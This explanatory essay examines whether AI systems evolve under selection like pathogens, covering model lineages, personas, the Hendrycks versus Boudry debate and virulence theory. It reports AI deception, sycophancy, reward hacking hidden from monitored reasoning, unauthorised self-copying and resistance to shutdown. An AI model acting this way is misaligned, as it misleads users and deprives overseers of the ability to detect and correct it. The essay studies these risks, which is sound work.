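# Which traits selection favours in widely deployed AI systems, and whether they evolve like pathogens

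## How AI systems come under selection

Companies, researchers and hobbyists release far more AI systems than people keep using. Developers build new models on old ones that did well, and programmers copy and adjust one another's instructions. If the systems that people like and copy are the ones that last, then after many rounds of selection they may be more accurate and useful, since people generally want that. They may also be more flattering or harder to give up, since these qualities can win users too.

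Biologists call this kind of process natural selection. They have studied it in pathogens, among other things, which depend on other organisms and may harm them while spreading. Chatbots also depend on people and may leave some of them worse off, so several writers have used the biology of disease to predict what AI systems will become. This approach works only if AI systems undergo selection.

### Lewontin's conditions

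The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. In the 1978 version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals differ (variation), offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble others (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Because the principles do not mention genes, people have tried to apply them to non-living things, such as ideas.

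They are a good first test, but not a complete one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a population can evolve even when two variants leave the same number of offspring, if one of them reproduces twice as fast. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, found that a trait may not spread even when parents with it have more offspring on average and their offspring tend to share it. This happens when the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. It could easily happen with AI. Suppose that long-winded models attract the most developers, and that most of those developers adapt the models to make them brief. Long-winded models would then have many descendants, but long-windedness would not become more common.

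Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in the AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* that AI development will probably meet all three conditions, and that selection will by default make AI systems selfish. Whether the conditions hold depends on what we count as reproducing. Richard Dawkins defined a "replicator" as anything that has copies, and David Hull added that it must pass on its structure largely intact. At least four things in AI fit that description, and some meet the conditions better than others.

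### Four things that people copy

**Model weights and their successors.** A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it behaves. They are copied exactly. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay by Raymond Douglas that applies the biology of parasites to AI characters, objected that language models are not Darwinian because copying introduces no errors for selection to work on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that single, monolithic models do not naturally have heritable variation, and that even a population of models will tend to converge if they all train towards the same goal.

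Both objections hold for identical copies of one set of weights. Variation enters when a developer makes a successor. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) therefore treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. A successor may inherit its parent's weights, architecture, training recipe or data, and it differs because the developer has changed some of these. Differential reproduction requires that success in use make a lineage more likely to become the basis for the next model. That is plausible, but Dalla Riva considers the full set of assumptions more realistic for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets, where the conditions for success can shift quickly and engineers can change the objective. Because only a few companies make the most advanced models, luck can also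 have a large effect on which lineages continue.

**Fine-tuned derivatives.** Fine-tuning a model means training it a little further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, records which model each derivative came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. The number of offspring varies greatly from model to model. One IBM model had eighteen direct offspring, and although only two of those had offspring of their own, the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

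Heredity also holds, since related models resembled one another considerably more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. People who fine-tune the same model evidently tend to change it in the same directions. The comparison used metadata (such as licence, language and task) and model documentation, so it did not measure whether models inherit behaviour such as honesty or flattery.

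An agent skill is a package, typically a file of instructions and code, that gives an AI agent a reusable ability. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than two million skills in public collections and analyses 137,470 of them. About two-thirds had at least one close relative, and in 95.3% of related pairs the two files had different authors. People copy a skill, rename it, translate its instructions or replace a block of code, and publish the result as new. This is clear evidence of heredity and variation, but it is less certain that some variants are copied more than others because of their traits. Within families that shared a name, 67% of the skills had a higher-quality variant, but this does not show that people copy the better variants more.

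**Personas and patterns of text.** A persona is a recognisable character that a language model adopts and that a prompt can call up again. Adele Lopez went through hundreds of accounts on Reddit and other sites for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), which describes personas that seemed to spread among users and models. Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* argues that the persona is only a symptom, and that the replicator is an underlying pattern of information that can persist in both models and people.

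An earlier post by Douglas, *Selection pressures on LM personas*, shows how such patterns might reproduce unequally. Some AI characters call themselves "Nova" when they tell users that they want to go on existing and want others to know of it. For contrast, Douglas invented "Stella", a character that denies being conscious and asks the user to delete the conversation. People discuss Nova online, and their discussions become training text for later models, while Stella leaves no such text. The argument is weakest on heredity, because patterns of text can mix freely and a strain may not stay recognisable for long. Companies also replace the models that carry it within months.

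### Who does the selecting

Unlike in nature, people do much of the selecting among AI systems, at several stages and with different aims. Developers compare several candidates using test scores, safety checks and expert testers' impressions, release one, and later decide when to retire it. Users choose which systems to keep using and pay for. People who fine-tune models choose which one to start from, and people who write prompts choose which existing prompts to copy.

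Platforms decide what to list, how to rank it and what to take down. But registries of agent skills do not track which file came from which, so a platform that removes a malicious skill may leave edited copies in circulation. Regulators can forbid a product or make a trait expensive to keep. It is unclear how much they influence open models. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers of these models respond more to the market and to community habits than to the threat of legal enforcement.

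These selectors can disagree about the same model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

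Where selection leads depends partly on who controls it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses a distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. The ChatGPT episode had elements of both. OpenAI controlled reproduction throughout, as a breeder does, but users who press a thumbs-up button, unlike a dog breeder with a particular dog in mind, have no plan for what chatbots should become.

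### Selection, training, design and chance

The GPT-4o update also shows how selection differs from training. In training by gradient descent, a program adjusts the weights of a single model in many small steps, without variants competing to be copied. When the training uses rewards, each step makes highly rated responses more likely. Dalla Riva calls this developmental optimisation, by analogy with the growth of one organism. In training the update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which it thinks probably amplified the shift towards agreement. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. Its decision to release the version based on that test was selection. User approval therefore influenced both training and selection, and someone who saw only the finished model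 could not tell how much of the flattery came from each.

Training and selection also differ in speed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a population that must adjust after its environment changes. Members of a lineage choose between two actions, and the lineage grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. Under Darwinian evolution, every lineage keeps its inherited behaviour and only the sizes of the lineages change, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so adaptation need not wait for a rare lineage to grow. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution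 is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest. But if the test that ranks the variants measures the wrong thing, more search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, and selection on real outcomes may correct the error only slowly.

Traits can also spread by deliberate design. An engineer can build a trait into every new model because the company wants it there, whether or not models with the trait have done well. The commenter who denied that language models are Darwinian argued that the goals of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are the better guide to future models. Another commenter replied that "Darwin still applies", because companies with popular models gain resources and tend to reuse the methods and data that produced them. The two views differ on what happens when a developer dislikes a trait that users like. The trait should disappear permanently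 if design dominates, but return, perhaps in a competitor's product, if selection does. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is evidence for the design view, at least over a few days.

A variant can also spread by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unequal reproduction alone does not distinguish selection from drift, which is random change in how common variants are. For selection, the difference between the variants must cause the difference in their numbers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance alone can change a population of AI agents. The experiment gave arithmetic problems to twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts. A neutral version randomly removed two agents each round and replaced them with agents whose prompts were rewritten copies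 of randomly chosen ones. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived, and the largest held 32% of the population, up from 5% at the start.

Average accuracy also rose in the neutral version, from 38% to 67%. The rise is not statistically significant with ten runs, but it may have occurred because the model that rewrote the prompts seems to have drifted towards more elaborate instructions. A trait can thus become more common because the copying process is biased towards it. Without a neutral comparison, it would be easy to mistake both results for selection.

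### A small advantage over time

Suppose that two variants of a chatbot start with 1,000 users each, and that one grows by 10% a month and the other by 12%. After *t* months the faster variant's share of all users is

1.12^*t* / (1.10^*t* + 1.12^*t*).

| Months | Users at 10% growth | Users at 12% growth | Share of the faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 12 | about 3,140 | about 3,900 | 55% |
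| 36 | about 30,900 | about 59,100 | 66% |

The slower-growing variant gains users every month even as its share falls. The faster-growing one would need about ten years to reach a 90% share, and few models stay on the market nearly that long. Small advantages therefore matter mainly if successors inherit them.

The example leaves out most of what makes real markets hard to interpret, including why one variant grows faster. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, left xAI out of one comparison because xAI's model had been free for a time. A free offer can spread a model regardless of its traits, and those traits spread with it. Assuming constant growth also hides how many users join and leave. The OpenRouter data show high turnover, yet two early groups of users, one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Claude 4 Sonnet, still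 had about 40% of their members after five months, well above later groups. The study's explanation is that the first model to solve a hard problem keeps the people who had that problem, even when newer models appear. If so, a model's timing can matter as much as its quality. Finally, the example omits the limited supply of users, the steady arrival of new variants, and the possibility that a variant's growth depends on how many people already use it.

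### Hosts and harm

In the comparison with pathogens, a host is whatever a replicator depends on to persist and spread. Virulence is the harm a replicator does to its host, which biologists measure as added mortality. Transmissibility is how easily the replicator passes from one host to the next. A pathogen that exploits its host more heavily may spread faster but also lose the host sooner, and the best-known theory of virulence concerns this trade-off.

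The host is harder to identify for an AI system than for a flu virus. It may be a user, a platform or another model, depending on what is being copied. Model weights need computers and a company willing to run them, and the company needs paying users. A copied prompt needs a model to act on it and a person to pass it on. Douglas treats both people and models as hosts of the patterns behind personas. "Virulence" therefore has no single meaning either. A chatbot might damage a user's judgement while its maker prospers, or satisfy the user but get its maker sued. Few of these harms resemble a host's death, and a cancelled subscription does not resemble it either.

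Whether selection acts against harm also depends on what the host is. Selection limits the harm a pathogen does to its host only where that harm cuts off further spread. A persona that depends on one long relationship with a user is selected against if it drives that user away. Douglas points out that a pattern that spreads through training data depends on the user only until the text is online, and that a pattern passing directly between AI systems would face no selection against harming people. Predicting whether AI systems will evolve towards mildness or harm therefore requires specifying the host and the route of spread.

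### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models of disease and of cultural change show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when selection favours harming a host, but they cannot show that AI systems satisfy those assumptions. Experiments on language models establish causes better, because the experimenter sets the rule for survival and can run a version without selection for comparison, but selection in the market may follow a different rule. Ratings and usage records show what real users favour, although the model whose answer wins a quick comparison may not be the one people keep using for a year.

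Public repositories record lines of descent among AI systems on a scale that few biologists could hope for, mostly in labels and documentation. Reports of personas that users pass on are the closest parallel to pathogens, but they are the weakest evidence of how common any trait is, because they start from characters that attracted attention and miss those that did not.

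## Arguments that selection will or will not make AI systems selfish

Selection can favour opposite traits, so knowing that AI systems undergo it is not enough to predict which traits will spread. Farmers have bred cattle to be calm, and cockfighters have bred roosters to be vicious. In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that competition would favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. Two philosophers replied that AI systems have more in common with farm animals than with wild ones. The debate continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where much of it concerned how well people can judge the systems they are selecting.

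### Hendrycks's argument

The argument begins with competition among the organisations that use AI. A company that hands its advertising or share trading to AI saves money, and its rivals must follow or lose business. Armies are under similar pressure. People check the systems' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a serious mistake the checks look like a needless expense, so managers drop them, set broader goals, and let the systems spend money and direct other systems. This can happen even if nobody wants it, as long as each organisation fears that a rival will go further.

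Companies copy the systems that perform well and abandon the rest, so Hendrycks expects natural selection to shape AI regardless of what any one developer intends. Selection could work fast because a new version of a program may take minutes to produce, while a human generation lasts decades.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it, is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over somebody's job often is too. Such behaviour might spread because agents with fewer constraints have more options. For example, if a company could choose between a marketing agent that must never break the law and one that must only avoid getting caught, the second could do everything the first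 could and more, so it should do better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Hendrycks expects deception and power-seeking to spread for much the same reason, and self-preservation to spread because a system that has been switched off can't achieve anything.

Natural selection sometimes produces cooperation too. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect us from AI systems far more capable than we are, because such systems would not be our relatives and would have little need of our favours. Even if some developers built considerate systems, others might build ruthless ones that outcompeted them. Hendrycks therefore looks for remedies in the design of AI systems' motives, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

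The argument that selection will make AI systems selfish depends largely on whether an agent that only tries to avoid getting caught breaking the law outperforms one that obeys it. It does so only if it rarely gets caught, or if someone else bears the penalty when it does. A company that has paid a large fine because of its AI system is unlikely to want another copy. The argument also moves quickly from spreading at others' expense, which is a very broad category, to the much more specific behaviours of lying and seizing power.

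### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but many processes that look little like evolution in the wild also meet them. To compare these processes, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One dimension is how accurately individuals are copied, and another is how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but they do not mutate. AI development also differs from the standard biological case in several ways.

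| | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, unplanned changes | Changes that designers choose, sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and older models |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Almost free of errors |
| Foresight | None | Engineers can partly predict what a change will do |

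When one company adopts a rival's training method, the method spreads even if the rival's own models leave no more descendants than before. This is horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between unrelated hosts or lineages. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect as lineages mix like this. That is not very reassuring, because bacteria also pass genes between unrelated cells, and antibiotic resistance often spreads that way.

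Foresight is more important to Boudry and Friederich's case. Animal breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, and competition to become a parent can be fierce, but the winners are the animals that suit the breeder. Farmers are unlikely to breed many calves from a bull that gores them. If developers likewise select for docility and obedience, harsh competition among AI systems could make them more docile. Competition among developers need not change this. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so competition can reward safety when customers can see the danger.

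The two philosophers also distinguish two meanings of "selfish". A cow's genes are selfish replicators in Dawkins's technical sense, which means they are common today because they were good at getting copied. That doesn't mean the cow is selfish in the ordinary sense, or that it wants to dominate the farm. By the same reasoning, we can't tell from the spread of a model's weights whether the model will pursue power.

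Boudry and Friederich's reply leaves some routes to selfishness open. It sets aside instrumental convergence, the argument that a capable system would seek to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal. This could happen without selection for self-preservation. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

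Docility can also be harmful. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers all press for AI that is obedient and helpful, even to the point of being "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". A chatbot that praises a bad business plan is not trying to seize power, but it may cost its user a great deal of money, and the user may like it more for the praise. The domestication argument therefore supports the claim that AI systems might not rebel much more strongly than the claim that they will be good for people.

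### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

In April 2026 PNAS published a paper on "evolvable AI" by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the term covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which Boudry equates with domestication and going feral.

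Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is already a small ecosystem of this kind. Such experiments have produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, though only inside sealed-off software. Müller and colleagues think that some current AI research is moving closer to these conditions. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The agents can become better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that the system remains a breeder scenario because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

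Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation or explicit instruction. They regard this as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, but not yet as evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators should not wait for certainty if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. This is a reason to act early, but it does not make the ecosystem scenario more likely.

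In practice, Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues less than it first appears, apart from a dispute over a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and would ban agents that replicate themselves in the wild. Müller and colleagues go further and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian research institute, want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. This seems hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can copy.

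Regulators would also need to know when a system has become evolvable enough to worry about. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five things:

- the ability to create new instances without human help;
- memories, instructions or tools that persist from one version to the next;
- ways of changing them;
- pressures that favour some versions over others;
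- access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud account.

A system could have several of these without reproducing in the wild, so the boundary between breeding and ecology is probably gradual. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, and would forbid those agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves unsupervised.

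### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders chose animals for the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, which did not make them harder to control. Developers, however, choose AI systems for cognitive capacity, and people can control other species because their own cognitive capacity is superior. Each successful generation of AI systems may therefore reduce the cognitive advantage that people need to stay in control.

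Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. People have selected them for strength for decades, and the best now far surpass any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before. On this view, intelligence alone does not produce a desire to dominate. Somebody must program that desire, or many generations of blind selection must produce it.

The chess example shows that a system can have great ability without a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write software, send messages and plan over several days has more ways to escape control if it ever acquires a reason to try. Müller and colleagues explain more fully why control might fail than why a capable system would turn against its breeders.

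In their reply, Müller and colleagues point out that usefulness and controllability can conflict, which creates a selection pressure that requires no wish to dominate. An agent that asks for permission before every purchase is easy to stop, but its owner may find the requests so tiresome that they prefer a rival that asks less often. If enough customers feel the same way, the market will favour agents that act with less supervision. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, although customers are still doing the selecting.

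### Many breeders

Farm animals usually have an owner who decides which of them will breed, but AI systems often have no equivalent. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, and criminals may favour systems that are good at attacking computers.

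Boudry responds that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers never coordinated their breeding of crops, and thousands of people shaped dogs through separate and often unconscious choices. Because those people wanted different things, dogs developed in different directions. Boudry suggests that varied human preferences could similarly make it harder for one selfish kind of AI to take over.

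This depends on the preferences differing, but the family trees of open models suggest that people often fine-tune in similar directions. If most users enjoy flattery, a million of them choosing independently will still produce more flattery. Having many breeders protects against one company's bad judgement but does little about a weakness that nearly everyone shares.

Boudry accepts that people may select AI for harmful ends, and compares engagement bait to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The harm came from human aims such as profit, and blind evolution played no part. Boudry therefore sees no point in calling such products selfish. Doing so would be like saying that poodles' genes manipulate our fondness for cute animals, when the simpler explanation is that people like fluffy dogs.

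That helps more in deciding who is responsible than in predicting which traits will spread. Tobacco companies controlled their product, yet cigarettes became common while killing many smokers. If AI follows the same pattern, selection can favour harmful traits even while people control its reproduction. It is enough for the people choosing the product to profit from it while the harm falls on others or is noticed by users too late.

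### What breeders cannot see

Breeders can select against a fault only after they notice it. Müller and colleagues argue that language models already show skill at deception, and that ordinary safety measures can leave hidden triggers in place. Both would make it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks most apparent deception comes from models continuing the kind of story they have been given, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like one. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on the trait. Boudry sees the opposite happening, since companies retrain models when they find deception.

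Müller and colleagues answer that people can only test complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, so rare failures may escape notice. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 tasks without a disaster. If people then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters daily. Selection against the failure would begin only after it had done some damage. Müller and colleagues also think it hardly matters whether deception comes from evolution or from training, because either kind could give a system leverage over people.

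Attempts to remove a trait can make this problem worse. Bacteria that resist an antibiotic survive it and multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect attempts to suppress an evolving AI system would likewise select for the ability to evade suppression. Boudry agrees that this could happen with feral AI, and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without truly catastrophic results. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, although this does not mean that the parasites become milder.

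Something similar can happen inside a developer's own laboratory. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

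During training, the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the answers. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Anyone judging progress by the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

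The run was small and was not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. It also involved training rather than selection among finished models, but selection could have the same effect. A company that rejected every candidate whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut would keep both the models that took no shortcuts and those that took them without saying so. Boudry's point that companies select against deception therefore holds only for the deception they detect.

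*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training on rewards). This might help developers tell whether a penalty reduces cheating or only makes models mention it less.

### A model of AI systems that design their successors

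Most of the arguments so far are verbal, and it can be hard to see which assumptions they need. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, builds a model for a future in which AI systems design the next generation while people still decide which designs to run. It starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait *z* changes in one generation:

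change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + *T*

Here *f* is an individual's fitness, or reproductive success, and *F* is the population's average fitness. The covariance measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. *T* is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by how much each parent reproduces. If offspring are exact copies, *T* is zero and average fitness can never fall. If they differ, *T* can cancel the effect of selection or add to it. In the neutral version of the simulated market, where survival was random, any real rise in accuracy would come mainly from *T*.

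Random mutations usually change an organism slightly, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore models evolution as an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. People cannot change these probabilities, but they control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants.

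Fitness does not have to rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, the population keeps getting worse, because people can choose only among the designs they have. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole lineage does. Harris measures this with the "lineage exponent", the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness over the generations. For example, a lineage that alternates between fitness 4 and fitness 1 doubles on average each generation, since the square root of 4 × 1 is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.5 has the same ordinary average but will eventually overtake it. A highly capable model with erratic successors may therefore lose to a less capable model whose successors are reliable.

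Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level under two further assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Whenever a very fit program appears, some of its offspring preserve its fitness permanently. The best locked lineages keep growing at nearly the maximum rate, while everything else grows more slowly and shrinks as a share of the population. A company does something a little similar when it keeps its best old model running while trying out new ones.

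The result becomes troubling if people allocate computing power by their own judgement. Suppose that they favour systems that are useful, but also favour systems that make themselves look useful. Harris represents this by adding two contributions to fitness:

*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>

In Harris's model, fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving the judges. Harris assumes that the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under these assumptions, evolution maximises both. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, so the highest possible fitness is 13. Once average fitness reaches 12.9, capability must contribute at least 9.9 on average. Deception must contribute at least 2.9, because capability cannot exceed 10 to make up for less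 deception.

The proof assumes that deceiving the judges increases fitness. If the judges catch every attempt and withdraw their support, honesty will have the higher fitness and, by the same mathematics, selection will favour it. If they catch only clumsy attempts, selection will favour skilful deception. Boudry's claim that companies punish deception and Müller and colleagues' claim that tests cannot reliably find it are, in effect, rival estimates of *f*<sub>D</sub>. The Google run is a small piece of evidence for the second estimate, because it shows that a penalty can make shortcuts harder to see without making them rarer.

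Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. A system could still cheat on the task, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This would be difficult for much of what people want from AI, including good advice and good company, which often has no objective score. Even a population close to maximum fitness could be dangerous if a single bad program can do unlimited harm.

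In the model, AI systems also cannot communicate, combine their code, or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Judges cannot learn from their mistakes, because each program's fitness is fixed. In a real company, evaluators might discover a trick and stop rewarding it, or systems might discover how the evaluators work. Harris's result is best read as a warning about what happens when deception keeps being rewarded, and it does not show how often that will happen.

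### When selection favours an accurate picture of the world

Selection could also make AI systems better informed, since a model that understands its tasks should usually do better at them. According to Dalla Riva, when this happens depends on the "task ecology", the mix of tasks on which a model is trained or judged. In this account, a model tracks the world if it distinguishes between any two situations whose differences matter to at least one of its tasks. It may treat situations as the same if their differences don't matter to any task.

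For a language model that predicts the next word, Dalla Riva proves that the lowest achievable error is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

where *Y* is the next word, *C* the text so far, *W* the true state of the world and *X* the model's internal representation of it. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the true state. The second is the extra error from lumping together states that should be separate, and it is zero only if the model preserves every distinction that affects the next word somewhere in training.

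Suppose that a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, and that in one kind of text the next word names the disease. A model that does not distinguish the diseases can do no better than give each name a probability of one half, which adds one bit to its loss each time. If such texts make up 1% of the training data, the average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per word. Any pressure to keep the model simple might then outweigh the gain from learning the difference, however important it is to the patient.

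Selection among finished models can help preserve the distinction, because developers and users judge models on things other than predicting text, which Dalla Riva calls the "evaluation ecology". If hospitals keep only models that can tell the two diseases apart, lineages that preserve the distinction will have more descendants. Further training on medical questions can have a similar effect. But if a distinction matters in neither training nor evaluation, neither will help preserve it.

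Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on small language models trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The languages represented states of the world. Selection in a population of these models produced a weak but persistent trend towards lower error. This supports the mechanism under controlled conditions, but distinguishing Italian from German is very different from distinguishing good advice from bad.

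To apply the theory to successive models, Dalla Riva assumes that a lineage's success depends on how accurately it represents the differences that matter for its tasks, and not on which other lineages are present. This assumption could fail if people choose a chatbot because their friends use it, since the most common model may then keep winning after a more accurate one arrives. Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing between laboratories weakens natural selection, whereas Dalla Riva argues that it can speed up the search for accurate models without changing where the search leads.

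Even where selection favours AI systems with an accurate picture of the world, it may not favour those that share it honestly. A system that can tell a sound business plan from a hopeless one is better able to give honest advice, but also to flatter the owner of the hopeless plan convincingly. Which behaviour spreads depends on whether users reward advice that proves right or advice they enjoy hearing.

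## How harm and spread trade off in pathogens

Pathogens commonly harm the hosts they depend on, but for much of the twentieth century many scientists expected them to evolve to become harmless. They reasoned that a germ that kills its host loses its home and its means of spreading, so natural selection should favour germs that leave the host alive. The pathologist Theobald Smith published an early version of this theory in 1904. According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, his own view was more complex than the famous version, in which every parasite becomes harmless given enough time.

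In the early 1980s, biologists showed that a pathogen may spread best if it does some harm. This challenged the idea that diseases become milder over time, which implied that the worst diseases would be the newest ones and that people could simply wait for them to improve.

### The trade-off hypothesis

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) traces the newer theory to Roy Anderson and Robert May, who proposed it in 1982 to explain what had happened to a rabbit virus, and to Paul Ewald, who used it in 1983 to explain why insect-borne diseases can be so severe. Both explanations start from the fact that a pathogen has to multiply inside its host. Making more copies makes it more likely to reach another host but also does more damage, and if the host dies sooner, the pathogen has less time to spread. Selection should therefore favour the level of harm that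 produces the most new infections in total.

Biologists measure that total with *R*<sub>0</sub>, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is still susceptible:

*R*<sub>0</sub> = β(α) / (μ + α + γ)

- α is virulence, the extra death rate that the infection causes.
- β(α) is the transmission rate, meaning the number of new infections per unit of time. It is written this way because it may depend on α.
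- μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
- γ is the rate at which hosts recover.

The denominator is the sum of the rates at which infections end, whatever the cause, and 1 divided by that sum is the average length of an infection. *R*<sub>0</sub> is therefore the rate of spread multiplied by that length.

*Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* points out that if nothing tied these quantities together, a pathogen could become more infectious, less deadly and harder for the host to clear all at once. According to the trade-off hypothesis, it can't, because transmission and harm both rise with the number of copies in the host. The outcome depends on how fast transmission rises. With μ + γ = 1, the table gives numbers proportional to *R*<sub>0</sub> for three strains under three assumptions.

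| Virulence (α) | Length of infection | Transmission unaffected by α | Transmission rises as the square root of α | Transmission rises in proportion to α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

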